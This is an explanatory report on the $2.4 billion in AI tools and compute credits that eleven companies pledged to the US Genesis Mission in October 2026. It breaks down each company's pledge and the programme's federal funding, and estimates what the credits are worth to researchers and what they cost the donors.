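# The $2.4 billion in AI credits pledged to US federal research in October 2026

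## The Genesis Mission and what a computing credit is

On 8 October 2026 the White House announced that eleven technology companies had pledged a combined $2.4 billion to the Genesis Mission, the US federal programme to speed up science with artificial intelligence (AI). The companies are giving AI tools and computing credits, not cash, as The Vanguard USA reported in *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms*.

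The White House presented the pledges as part of a new start for American research in its fact sheet *Trump Administration Announces the Most Ambitious Set of Science Initiatives This Century* (2026). The programme that is to receive them was less than a year old at the time. It had grown quickly, and several of its parts and budgets are easy to confuse.

### The executive order

President Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 with Executive Order 14363, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). In it he compared the effort to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The federal government holds what the order calls the world's largest collection of scientific datasets, built up over decades of public research. The Mission is to train AI models on those data, then use them to test hypotheses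 and automate parts of research.

Three people share leadership of the Mission. The order makes the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, responsible for carrying it out within the Department of Energy (DOE). Darío Gil, DOE's Under Secretary for Science, is the Mission's director. Michael Kratsios, who advises the president on science and directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), provides "general leadership" and coordinates the other agencies. In July 2026 the White House called the Mission "led by the White House", while most news reports call it a DOE programme, and the order gives some basis for both descriptions.

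Trump's order provided no money and applies "subject to available appropriations", meaning as far as Congress provides funds. CBS News reported that the source of funding was unclear in *Trump signs executive order launching "Genesis" mission to expedite scientific discovery* (2025). On 10 December 2025 DOE put $320 million under the Genesis name, which the computing specialist Glenn Lockwood describes as "recolored" funding. By his breakdown, $79 million went to SciDAC, a long-standing DOE programme for scientific computing, $16 million to DIII-D, a fusion experiment that has run for decades, and $40 million to a new American Science Cloud.

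At an event in April 2026, Gil praised Congress's support but said the Mission would need more, and pointed to a gap in the government's AI supercomputing capacity (Liu, 2026, *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*). The Mission could therefore use donated processor time.

DOE states the Mission's aim as doubling the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. The White House has also written of doubling the country's research *output*. That is an easier target than doubling productivity, which is output per dollar or per researcher, because a country can raise output by spending more. Neither body gave a unit of measurement when it announced the goal, so it is hard to say what would count as success. In October 2026 DOE started a "metascience" initiative, meaning research into how research works, to advance the goal, according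 to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science* (2026).

### The Platform and the Challenges

At the centre of the Mission is the American Science and Security Platform, which DOE is to build and operate. The Platform is a connected service more than a single machine. Under the order it has to combine:

- the supercomputers of DOE's 17 national laboratories with secure cloud computing, meaning computers that users rent over the internet;
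- AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks of many steps on their own, and other software for modelling and design;
- foundation models for particular sciences, meaning large models that researchers can adapt to many tasks;
- access to federal, open and proprietary datasets;
- equipment for experiments and manufacturing that AI directs.

The White House, in *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025), described the intended result as a "closed-loop" system. In such a system, a model proposes an experiment, a robotic laboratory runs it, and the result goes back into the model, which proposes the next one. DOE expects the finished Platform to draw on about 40,000 of its scientists, engineers and technical staff, and called it the most complex and powerful scientific instrument ever built, in a statement quoted in insideHPC's *DOE Launches HPC-AI-Quantum 'Genesis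 Mission' Research Platform* (2025).

That describes a plan. The order gave Wright 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to "seek to demonstrate" a first working version on at least one research problem. In mid-September, DOE's web page, *The Genesis Mission* (2025), still said the Mission "is building" the Platform.

The Mission's design included companies from the beginning. The order gave Wright 90 days to identify computing resources for it, including the government's own machines and resources "available through industry partners." Donated credits are one way for companies to provide computing.

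The Platform is to be used on a set of problems called the National Science and Technology Challenges. In his order, Trump asked for at least 20, in fields such as fusion energy, biotechnology, critical materials and semiconductors. DOE published 26 in February 2026. By July the list had grown to 33, with some new challenges and others split off from existing ones, as FedScoop reported in *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026).

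The October credits are for work on the Challenges, but these are so broad that the condition does not narrow the credits' use very much. In one Challenge, the Department of Health and Human Services will combine long-running health studies with the Environmental Protection Agency's chemical monitoring data to look for the causes of chronic disease. NASA and DOE will run AI on more than 150 petabytes of data from telescopes and spacecraft (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). The Defense Department and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons, want to design and test weapon components faster. Another Challenge is titled "Predicting Living Systems", which could cover a good part of biology.

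### The companies and the Consortium

DOE brought companies in by stages. On 18 December 2025 it announced memorandums of understanding, which are statements of intent to work together, with 24 organisations. DOE's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists most of the large American AI and cloud firms, including Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The bar for joining was low, since each organisation had either answered a DOE request for information or already had a relevant project with the department or its laboratories. Of the eleven companies that pledged in October 2026, all but AMP, Crusoe, Emerald AI and Micron were on this first list.

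The same announcement contains a promise that whatever the partners produce for the Mission will be "architecture-agnostic", meaning it should not depend on one maker's hardware or system design. That promise is relevant to any later gift of one company's products.

The Genesis Mission Consortium followed in February 2026, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). Outside organisations contribute to the Mission through the Consortium, and the October pledges were made to it. In July 2026 its members were the 17 national laboratories, five NNSA plants and sites, and 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies, according to the Department of Energy (DOE, 2026). Universities were largely absent at that point, although they lead many of the Mission's projects, and DOE said it was beginning to bring them in.

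### The July expansion and three figures

Until the summer of 2026 the Mission was mainly DOE's affair. On 22 July Kratsios announced that more than 15 federal agencies would take part, with over $5 billion in federal commitments. They will contribute research awards, datasets and facilities, and will use DOE's Platform, as the White House set out in *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). (The count of agencies is soft. Rozen (2026), in *Feds commit $5B to AI-powered research for construction*, gave 15, and FedScoop gave 20.)

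DOE also announced its first large batch of research projects that day, and reports have since confused three separate numbers.

The $5 billion is the total the agencies say they will put towards the Challenges. The White House gave no breakdown with its announcement, but some agencies published their own shares. The Defense Department expected to commit over $200 million in fiscal year 2026 and more than $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027, which had not yet begun. The National Science Foundation announced $400 million over four years for 20 laboratories that researchers can program remotely, $83 million for data centres and planning grants, and $100 million for datasets that AI can use. Those items come to about $2.1 billion, spread over periods from one year to four, so the $5 billion is not a yearly budget.

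The $293 million is much smaller and belongs to DOE alone. The department offered it in March 2026, when it invited teams from national laboratories, universities and industry to propose ways to apply AI to the Challenges.

DOE chose the 278 projects from the proposals it received. Mark Skinner (2026) of SSTI, an organisation that follows state and federal technology policy, counts 168 led by universities, 87 by DOE and NNSA laboratories, 19 by companies and four by nonprofits. Companies are far more often partners than leaders, and 157 of them take part in at least one project, compared with 142 universities. This is partly because DOE required the larger teams to include an industry partner.

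Skinner also wrote that the 278 awards share "up to $5 billion", and Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, described the $5 billion as money for an effort "across 278 projects". The average award size shows that this is wrong. Split among 278 projects, $5 billion would come to about $18 million each, while the $293 million that DOE offered would come to a little over $1 million each, a normal size for a research grant. GovConWire reported the $5 billion and the $293 million separately.

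DOE added 18 awards in October 2026, including 12 large "Phase II" projects totaling $159 million. It now counts 297 projects in the first-year portfolio, although adding 18 to the earlier 278 gives 296.

The funding and plans described so far are all federal. The October pledges are in addition to these, and they consist of AI credits rather than money.

### What a compute credit is

A compute credit is a prepaid balance, stated in dollars, that the holder can spend only on one provider's computing or AI services.

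Suppose a university laboratory receives a $10,000 credit from a cloud company. The laboratory runs its programs on the company's processors, and the company subtracts the cost from the balance. If an hour on one AI processor costs $2.50 (an invented price), the credit buys 4,000 processor hours, enough to keep eight processors busy for about three weeks. The laboratory cannot use the credit to pay a doctoral student or buy chemicals, and it cannot move the balance to a rival cloud that charges $2 an hour. Once the balance runs out, the laboratory has to find money to keep running its programs.

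Credits from a company that sells access to an AI model work the same way, except that the company measures and prices use in tokens. A token is a unit of text, either a short word or a piece of a longer one, and averages roughly three-quarters of an English word. Providers usually charge for both the tokens a user sends and those the model produces. At a hypothetical flat price of $5 per million tokens, the laboratory's $10,000 would cover two billion tokens, or about 1.5 billion words. No person could use that many by typing questions, but an AI agent that reads papers, writes code, runs it and reviews its own work can use tokens much faster, and agents are a large part of what the Mission wants to use.

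*O companie nouă donează Casei Albe 100 de milioane de dolari* (2026), by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, draws on reporting by Politico and compares credits to a voucher or prepaid subscription that the holder cannot turn into cash. According to the article, researchers want credits because training and running large models can take thousands of specialised processors at once. Most small laboratories cannot buy that many, so they rent time from the big providers and pay by use, as they do for electricity.

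Credits are a type of in-kind contribution, meaning goods or services given instead of money. Other types include software licences, equipment and the working time of a company's engineers. The distinction between in-kind contributions and money is easy to miss in the Mission's totals. When DOE added up its partners' support in July 2026, it combined computing credits, access to AI models, cloud infrastructure and scientific expertise with direct funding in one total. The dollar value of an in-kind contribution depends on the price assigned to it, and the White House did not explain how the companies had priced theirs in October.

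### "Super intelligence"

The October fact sheet describes the pledges as "SI for science tools and compute credits". SI stands for "super intelligence", and readers who know that term from elsewhere will probably misunderstand its use here.

On 29 September 2026, nine days before the summit, Trump signed an order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". A week earlier, Trump had complained at the United Nations that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", as MeriTalk reported in *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The order's third section, which the Hindustan Times printed in *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* (2026), gives SI the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" already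 has in federal law, which is broad enough to include ordinary machine-learning software. Kratsios had 60 days to propose a new definition for Congress to consider.

Outside the government, "superintelligence" usually refers to a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities. Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the difference in meaning was still causing confusion in December. Agencies do not have to revise older documents, so the Mission's documents change from "AI" to "SI" over time. The 2025 executive order and the July announcements use "AI", as does Kratsios's report *Science: A New Golden Age* (2026), from which the October summit took its name. DOE's October fact sheet uses "embodied SI" for AI in robots. The two terms mean the same thing in all these documents, and the "SI tools" in the $2.4 billion are AI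 products of the kind that the companies already sell.

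## The October 2026 announcement and the eleven pledges

The companies' pledges were one of many items on 8 October 2026, when OSTP hosted a summit titled "Science: A New Golden Age" at the Institute of Peace in Washington. The White House published its fact sheet that morning. Kratsios called it the most transformative day for American science since the government reshaped federal research after the Second World War. Trump spoke briefly and gave medals to several technology executives, according to The Straits Times' *Trump secures US$2.4 billion AI pledge as he honours tech executives*.

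### The $6 billion package

The administration valued everything it announced that day at more than $6 billion, from government, industry, universities and philanthropy. IANS's *Trump unveils $6 billion US science push* (2026) gave prices for most of the items, and MeriTalk and The Vanguard USA reported others:

- $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits from the eleven companies;
- $1.8 billion for computer models of cells and other biological systems, from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), DOE and Biohub, a nonprofit research organisation;
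- $1 billion for scientific computing and training, from universities, industry and the state of Georgia;
- up to $350 million from the Defense Department for quantum computing;
- more than $310 million from companies and philanthropies for the X-Labs Consortium, which will support independent research teams;
- $215 million from DOE for a competition to build quantum computers that keep working despite errors in their parts;
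- $159 million from DOE for the Phase II Genesis projects;
- more than $100 million from the National Science Foundation (NSF) and DOE for AI-enabled instruments and automated laboratories;
- $100 million for a fellowship that combines AI with doctoral training in science and engineering.

These items total about $6.4 billion, which is consistent with the official figure, although the White House may not have counted exactly the same ones. The corporate pledges are the largest item, at almost two-fifths of the total. Together with the Georgia investment and the X-Labs money, they bring the non-federal share to at least $3.7 billion, well over half of the package. The exact federal share is unclear because IANS did not report how NIH, DOE and Biohub will divide the $1.8 billion. The package does not include the $5 billion that federal agencies committed in July or an earlier $1.5 billion NSF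 programme for independent research laboratories.

Some of the summit's other computing plans work differently from credits. In the Southeast, a new consortium of more than 14 universities from 10 states plans to build large computers and share them, and five universities in the Carolinas started a smaller hub, as The Vanguard USA reported. Unlike a credit, which can be spent only once, a computer that a university owns can be used until it wears out.

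### The eleven companies

The White House gave a single dollar figure for each company. The table adds the term of the pledge where the company's plans are known.

| Company | Main business | Pledge ($ million) | Term | Average per year ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | AI processors | 1,000 | 5 years | 200 |
| AMD | Processors | 500 | Not reported | – |
| OpenAI | AI models | 200 | Not reported | – |
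| Anthropic | AI models | 150 | 3 years | 50 |
| Google | AI models and cloud computing | 150 | Not reported | – |
| AMP | Pooled computing capacity (probably) | 100 | Not reported | – |
| Emerald AI | Power-management software | 100 | Not reported | – |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Cloud computing | 50 | 3 years | Up to 17 |
| Armada | Portable data centres | 50 | Not reported | – |
| Crusoe | AI data centres and cloud computing | 50 | Not reported | – |
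| Micron | Memory chips | 50 | Not reported | – |
| **Total** | | **2,400** | | |

The eleven pledges add up to $2.4 billion: $1.7 billion from the three largest, $300 million from Anthropic and Google combined, $200 million from AMP and Emerald AI combined, and $200 million from the four pledges of $50 million each. Nvidia and AMD, which both design AI processors, pledged $1.5 billion of the total, or 62.5%.

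Cloud companies and AI developers pledged less than a third of the total, which is surprising because "compute credits" suggests free use of a donor's own service. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together pledged $500 million, and AWS, Crusoe, Armada and AMP together pledged $250 million. The remaining $1.65 billion comes from three chipmakers and a company that makes software for managing electricity. A chipmaker can give credits, for example by paying for time on a cloud that runs on its chips. But it could also give hardware, software or its engineers' time, and the White House's wording, "SI for science tools and compute credits", could cover all of these.

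Some press reports wrongly named xAI and Palantir among the eleven donors. Nextgov/FCW's *Inside the White House meeting on its AI Genesis Mission* (2025) shows that xAI became a Genesis Mission partner in December 2025, so the confusion may come from that earlier list. *OpenAI, Anthropic и AMD вложат более $1 млрд в научную программу Трампа* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, put the combined contribution of OpenAI, Anthropic and AMD at more than $1 billion, but the White House's figures for the three total $850 million. Wilkinson wrote that technology companies were "putting more money into" the Mission, which is misleading because they pledged AI credits.

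### What Nvidia's billion covers

Nvidia's own account of its pledge does not fit the White House's description very well. In a press release on the day of the summit, Nvidia announced "commitments valued at $1 billion" over the next five years, an average of $200 million a year. It listed three uses:

- support for research at American universities and colleges;
- investments to speed up American work on quantum computing;
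- support for cloud providers that serve the needs of the US government.

The university support could well consist of computing credits, though it could also consist of hardware or grants. The other two uses are further from what most people would understand by a credit for scientists. An "investment" in quantum computing might mean buying shares in quantum companies, which Nvidia would then own. Support for cloud providers would go to businesses that are among the main buyers of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia may have good reasons for both uses, and researchers may eventually benefit, but neither would directly give them computing time.

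Nvidia did not divide the billion among the three uses, so the amount available to researchers is unknown. Nvidia's pledge is 42% of the $2.4 billion total. If credits and tools for researchers made up a third of it (an arbitrary share), the eleven pledges would contain at most $1.73 billion in credits and tools.

The White House and Nvidia also describe the recipients differently. According to the White House, the pledges support the Genesis Mission Consortium. Nvidia did not mention the Consortium in its release, and said the money was for advancing AI for science and quantum computing across the United States. It invited scientists to work with it on research using its computing resources. It also described its existing work with DOE, including building the department's largest supercomputer for scientific research at Argonne National Laboratory, but did not say whether any of that work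 counts towards the $1 billion.

The release ends with the usual legal notice for a listed company, in which Nvidia warns that its plans are "not guarantees of future performance". That warning also applies to pledges.

### Anthropic and AWS

Anthropic's offer is much closer to what the White House described. CoinGape's *Anthropic Backs U.S. Genesis Mission With $150 Million to Expand Claude AI* reported that the company committed $150 million over three years, or $50 million a year. Researchers will get access to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and Claude Code, its programming tool. They will also get credits for the API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send work to the model. Anthropic will train staff, help agencies start their first AI projects, and work with federal laboratories on fusion energy and quantum computing.

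The offer covers more than 15 agencies, including NASA, NIH and NSF. Split evenly among 15 agencies, it would give each about $3.3 million a year. That could pay for a lot of model use at a small agency, but NIH supports a very large number of researchers, and heavy users of AI agents could spend that much quickly.

Anthropic and DOE had already announced a multi-year partnership in December 2025 on energy, the life sciences and scientific productivity, which could affect work at all 17 national laboratories. The October pledge extends this to other agencies. CoinGape did not report whether the $150 million includes what Anthropic had already promised DOE.

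AWS set up the Golden Age of Science Accelerator, a programme that will provide up to $50 million in cloud credits over three years, according to MeriTalk. That is an average of at most about $17 million a year. Federal science agencies and their research partners can submit project proposals, and AWS will apply the credits to contracts that the winners already hold. AWS will give less than $50 million if it approves few proposals or if researchers leave some of their credits unspent.

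The pledges from Nvidia, Anthropic and AWS make up exactly half of the $2.4 billion, and together average up to $267 million a year. The yearly total for all eleven pledges depends on how quickly the other eight companies deliver. If they spread their pledges over three years, the total would be about $667 million a year for three years, then $200 million a year for two years, all from Nvidia. If they took five years, it would be about $507 million a year for the first three years.

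### AMD and the smaller companies

AMD's $500 million pledge is the second largest. MeriTalk, IANS and Wilkinson all reported the amount without saying how long the pledge runs or what AMD will give.

AMD also contributes to the Genesis Mission through Lux, a supercomputer that Oak Ridge National Laboratory opened to scientific users in November 2026. Lux uses AMD's processors and software and came out of a partnership between the company and DOE, according to AMD's announcement. It ranked 14th on that month's list of the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers. Genesis projects with time on Lux include the design of fusion power plants, AI models for developing materials, and forecasts of water availability and river temperature in the Tennessee Valley.

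Equipment of this kind would be natural for a chipmaker to contribute, but AMD and DOE must have planned Lux well before the summit, because Oak Ridge opened it only a month afterwards. If AMD counts its share of Lux towards the $500 million, that part of the pledge is not new. Otherwise, the form of the whole $500 million is unknown.

AMP's $100 million probably comes through a new company called National Compute. Antena 3, citing Politico, reported that National Compute planned to donate $100 million in computing credits to the Genesis Mission and announce it at an event with Kratsios on the Thursday of the summit. The White House's list doesn't include National Compute by name, but it does include AMP with the same amount. This evidence is circumstantial, though no other entry on the list seems to fit the donation. The White House declined to comment to Politico on the donation or National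 Compute's plans.

National Compute wants to create a grid for computing, similar to the one for electricity. It collects capacity from many sources, including laboratories' own computer clusters and cloud companies that use processors from Nvidia, AMD or Google. Its customers can buy as much as a task needs, reserve a large block for a big project, or connect their own machines to the network, and they pay for what they use. The company aims to gather 2 gigawatts of capacity by 2030, and had 750 megawatts allocated by October. (People in the industry measure data centres by the electricity they draw.)

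If AMP's credits work this way, they will be less restrictive than most of the others. A researcher with an AWS credit has to use AWS, but a researcher with a National Compute credit could in principle choose among several suppliers and several makes of chip. The model could also lead to double counting, because Crusoe, one of National Compute's backers, is also one of the eleven donors, with its own pledge of $50 million. If researchers spend National Compute credits on Crusoe's machines, somebody has to make sure that the same processor hours do not count towards both pledges.

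Emerald AI stands out on the list because it makes software for managing data centres' electricity use and does not sell computing. When the local grid is under strain, its software, Emerald Conductor, can reduce or shift less urgent computing work and use on-site batteries or generators, while protecting work that cannot wait. A data centre that can cut its demand at such times may be able to connect to the grid sooner, according to Nvidia (2026), which announced a joint project with Emerald AI in March. Emerald AI joined the Consortium around the start of July, according to FedScoop's *Energy adds more AI startups to Genesis Mission Consortium*.

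Emerald AI's $100 million pledge is nearly half of all the funding it has raised. The company raised $150 million in August 2026 from investors including Nvidia, which brought its total since it was founded to just over $220 million, according to Under30CEO's *Data Center Power Startup Emerald AI Raises $150M* (2026). A young company would hardly give away half its capital, so the figure is most likely the price Emerald AI puts on its software and its engineers' time. Software costs very little to copy, so the company could fulfil the pledge without spending anything close to $100 million. The gift does not directly give scientists computing time, but it may still be useful, because DOE's laboratories run large data centres that might use the product and one of the Mission's Challenges concerns expanding the electricity grid.

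The same news reports give only the amount pledged by Armada, Crusoe and Micron, which is $50 million each. Crusoe rents out AI processors, so it could easily offer ordinary cloud credits. Armada's portable data centres might suit research stations far from large computing sites. Micron makes memory chips for other companies' machines and has no obvious service that researchers could spend credits on, so its contribution is more likely to be hardware or expertise.

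### OpenAI, Google and the July round

The news reports are equally brief about what OpenAI will provide for its $200 million and Google for its $150 million. But both companies had published more detailed offers less than three months earlier, which show the kinds of things each was willing to give.

On 22 July 2026, at the first Genesis Mission Summit, the Department of Energy announced more than $800 million in partner commitments through the Consortium. The department did not list them by company, so the size of most contributions is unknown.

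OpenAI set out its part in OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026). Three of the items have a price:

- $4 million in access to Codex, its coding agent, for about 2,000 Genesis researchers;
- $3 million in API use for two large research campaigns;
- up to $10 million in API use for researchers who pay $2.5 million for it.

One of the two campaigns would look for superconductors (materials that carry electricity without resistance) that work at higher temperatures and practical pressures. The other would map the areas of science where AI can already make progress from existing knowledge and data, without new experiments. OpenAI also offered some laboratory researchers its biology model, GPT-Rosalind, and early or wider access to other models and features, but put no price on these.

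The third item is a 75% discount, so the value of the July offer depends on how it is counted. The offer is worth $17 million at face value, or $14.5 million after subtracting the $2.5 million that researchers would have to pay.

OpenAI's October pledge is almost twelve times the larger of those figures. The Codex offer comes to about $2,000 per researcher. At that rate, the $200 million pledge would cover 100,000 people, two and a half times the number of DOE staff due to contribute to the Platform. The new pledge must therefore involve many more agencies, much heavier use by each researcher, several years of access, or some combination, but it has no published term, so it is unclear which.

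*Accelerating the frontiers of scientific discovery*, by Google executives Kohli and Narain (2026), describes the company's July offer of $40 million in AI tokens and cloud credits. Researchers with Genesis awards would get access to Google's scientific models. These include AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and how they interact with other molecules, and AlphaEvolve, an agent that designs algorithms. Google also promised tens of thousands of people at the national laboratories one year of Gemini for Government, the version of its AI assistant for public bodies.

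Those people include operations and management staff as well as researchers. The $40 million covers both an assistant that helps with a laboratory's paperwork, which may save scientists time, and processor hours for simulations. Because the service is limited to one year, the laboratories will have to renew or replace it in 2027. Google's October pledge might pay for that, or for similar access at other agencies, but this is unclear from the news reports.

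Microsoft also took part in July. According to Engadget's *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*, it created an office called SPARK to coordinate its research partnerships and backed the Mission with cloud and AI credits. The article did not give an amount for the credits. Microsoft is not among the eleven October donors.

### Whether the October total includes earlier pledges

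The administration said in July that more industry partnerships would follow in the coming months, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Administration Commits Over $5B To Genesis Mission*. The October pledges may be that next round, but it is unclear whether the $2.4 billion is separate from the $800 million DOE reported in July. Both totals consist of contributions to the same Consortium, and MeriTalk, IANS and Wilkinson all reported the $2.4 billion without relating it to the July figure.

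The AWS pledge gives the clearest reason to suspect that some of the credits had been announced before. In February 2026, AWS announced an AWS Genesis Accelerator Initiative, worth up to $50 million in credits over three years, for AI projects in energy, biotechnology, quantum science and similar fields. ExecutiveBiz's *AWS Launches 2 Federal Credit Programs* (2026) described that programme as support for DOE, the national laboratories and other federal research bodies. The October programme has a different name and covers a wider group of agencies, but it has the same maximum value, the same length and much the same purpose. AWS may now be running two science programmes worth up to $100 million in total, or it may have widened and renamed the February one. MeriTalk called the October programme new, which suggests but does not prove that there are two.

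Most of the October total must be new, though. Even if it included the entire July round, about $1.6 billion would be new. It is very unlikely to include the whole round, since Microsoft contributed in July but is not on the October list, and some of the Consortium's July members were nonprofits and philanthropies. Even if Google's $150 million includes its earlier $40 million, the other $110 million is new. Similarly, at least $183 million of OpenAI's pledge would be new.

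The combined value of the two rounds is therefore between $2.4 billion and $3.2 billion, and probably nearer the top of that range. The range accounts only for double counting between the two announcements. A company could also have included work it had planned anyway, as AMD may have done with Lux, and there would be no way to tell from either total.

### What the White House left open

The White House did not say over what period the pledges will be delivered or how the agencies will share them, as The Vanguard USA pointed out. It also did not explain how the companies calculated the pledges' dollar values. The individual companies' plans fill some of these gaps, but they also show that the eleven figures measure different things. Nvidia's is a five-year budget for several purposes, AWS's is a ceiling, and Emerald AI's probably comes from a price list. The announced figures add up correctly,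 but the total does not measure any one thing that researchers will receive.

Supply was also a practical problem, because demand for AI computing was very high in October 2026 and the largest cloud companies could sell their capacity at good prices. The Straits Times reported that it was unclear how the companies would set capacity aside for scientists given this demand. The big providers often prefer long contracts with the largest AI laboratories, according to Antena 3, and smaller laboratories and companies already struggle to get the computing they need.

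Credits alone do not solve this, because they cover the cost of computing without reserving any processors. A research group might hold $1 million in credits and need 500 processors at once for two weeks. If the provider has promised those processors to a paying customer, the group has to wait or split its work into smaller pieces. The companies could avoid this by reserving a fixed amount of capacity for Genesis researchers, but the White House announced no such reservation with the pledges.

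## What a dollar of credit is worth

A company that pledges $50 million in credits calculates that figure from its own prices. Researchers may get work worth much less than $50 million from the credits, and the company may spend even less to provide them.

The value to researchers is roughly what they would otherwise have paid for the same work:

> value to researchers = face value × share used before expiry × (price of the same work elsewhere ÷ list price)

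The list price is the provider's published price before any discount. If a laboratory uses its credit at a list price of $10 an hour but could rent an equally good processor elsewhere for $7, each dollar of credit saves it 70 cents.

The cost to the company depends on whether it has spare capacity. If some of its processors are idle:

> cost to the company = face value × share used × (marginal cost ÷ list price)

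Marginal cost is the extra cost of serving one more user. In an existing data centre, this is mostly electricity, so it can be far below the list price. But if every processor is busy, the donated work displaces paid work, and the company loses that revenue.

Suppose a company gives $50 million in credits, and researchers use 60% of them before they expire. Suppose also that the researchers could have bought equivalent work elsewhere for 70% of the list price, and that the company's marginal cost is 40% of the list price. The credits are then worth $21 million to researchers (50 × 0.6 × 0.7) and cost the company $12 million (50 × 0.6 × 0.4). If the company had no idle processors, it would instead give up as much as $30 million in sales. The unused $20 million costs the company nothing and is worth nothing to researchers, but it still counts toward the announced $50 million.

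Even $21 million is a high estimate, because the formula assumes researchers would have bought the computing anyway. A laboratory that would rather hire a chemist gets less value from $21 million of processor time than from $21 million in cash.

### What $50 million buys

At $2.50 an hour, the invented price used earlier, $50 million buys 20 million processor hours, enough to run about 2,280 processors for a year. Actual prices in late 2026 were higher and depended heavily on the processor.

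Nvidia's H100 and H200 AI processors belong to its Hopper generation, and its B200 and B300 belong to the newer Blackwell generation. In mid-October, an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* gave a transaction price of $6.53 an hour for the H200. The rocket company SpaceX, which also rents out AI processors, was asking $10 to $12 an hour for Blackwell processors in small clusters.

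| Processor | Price per hour | Hours for $50 million | Processors running for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, completed rentals | $2.74 | 18.2 million | 2,080 |
| H100, median advertised price | $3.53 | 14.2 million | 1,620 |
| H200, completed rentals | $6.53 | 7.7 million | 870 |
| Blackwell, small clusters at SpaceX | $10–12 | 4.2–5.0 million | 480–570 |

The newer processors do more work per hour, so the table exaggerates the difference in how much research the money would pay for.

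Tokens are harder to convert because their price varies so much between models. At the $5 per million assumed earlier, $50 million buys 10 trillion tokens. The number of people that would supply may be a more useful measure, and Uber's use of Claude Code gives some idea of it. *Alarmzeichen für NVIDIA-Aktie?* (2026), citing The Information and Bloomberg, reports that Uber's roughly 5,000 engineers each ran up $500 to $2,000 a month, and that the company used up its whole 2026 AI budget by April. It then capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month.

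At that cap, $50 million would cover about 2,800 people for a year, and the $2,000 per researcher in OpenAI's July offer of Codex would last a heavy user about 40 days.

### List prices and expiry dates

The completed H100 rentals cost 78% of the median advertised price, which suggests that a researcher might be able to buy the same work for about 22% below the list price. However, EconoTimes warned against comparing the two prices directly, because they come from different data.

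SpaceX's prices suggest a similar gap. *Sold Out* (AI Central, 2026) reports that Google pays the company $920 million a month for 110,000 Nvidia processors, or about $11.50 per processor per hour. SpaceX was asking smaller customers for $15 or more at the time. Google seems to have paid about a quarter less, though the processors may not be identical. A single laboratory could not get Google's rate, but the federal government might if it bought for all its laboratories at once. So 70% is a plausible ratio for a large buyer and probably too low for a small one.

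Some credits also cannot be used for the cheapest ways to buy computing. Under AWS's terms (AWS 2024), promotional credits normally cannot pay upfront fees for Savings Plans and Reserved Instances, which give discounts to customers who commit to long-term use. The credits also do not cover training, professional services or most products from other sellers on AWS's marketplace. Recipients cannot sell or transfer the credits, and AWS does not sell them, so there is no market price to compare with their face value.

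The share of credits that researchers use depends a lot on the expiry date. Credits from AWS's ordinary research programme expire after one year, and AWS does not automatically extend them because each award comes out of that year's budget. A laboratory that takes six months to hire a programmer and prepare its data has only six months left to use its credits. It might then run large jobs of little scientific value in the last few weeks to use up the balance. The formula would count those credits as used, so a high rate of use can overstate how much researchers benefited.

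Cautious laboratories will also shut down their programs with some credit unspent, because AWS requires a credit card on the account and charges it for any use after the credit runs out or expires.

AWS's federal programmes have a longer window. Its *Government Accelerator Initiatives* lists three, each worth up to $50 million over 2026 to 2028: a defence programme, the Genesis programme from February and the Golden Age of Science programme from October. The October programme is therefore separate from the February one, not a renaming of it. However, its "three years" end on 31 December 2028, less than 27 months after the summit. Agencies will also use up some of that time completing certain milestones, which they must certify before they receive any credits.

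The general terms let AWS cancel promotional credits at any time. Doing this to a federal science agency would be embarrassing for AWS, but a laboratory that plans a three-year project around credits still runs that risk.

### What the company gives up

Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026 and took in $16.29 billion, according to its IPO filing, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Serving therefore cost about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, down from 88 cents a year earlier. If researchers used all of Anthropic's $150 million pledge, serving them at the 2026 rate would cost the company about $22 million.

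This is an average cost, so it is only a rough guide to the marginal cost. It also compares costs with what customers paid, which may be less than the list price.

A bigger problem is that Anthropic has no idle processors. It told investors that "customer demand exceeds available compute", so donated use competes with paid use. At worst, the pledge would cost the company close to $150 million in lost sales. It could avoid that by taking processors from its own research or by renting more at a high price. Sacra reported that Anthropic bought $5 billion of higher-cost short-term computing in the third quarter, which was the main reason its revenue per dollar of computing fell from $2.08 to $1.72.

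The true cost is probably between $22 million and $150 million, and Anthropic can easily afford even the higher figure. The pledge averages $50 million a year, about 0.1% of the company's revenue at its mid-2026 pace. Tom's Hardware estimated that free public access to Claude cost up to $640 million in six months.

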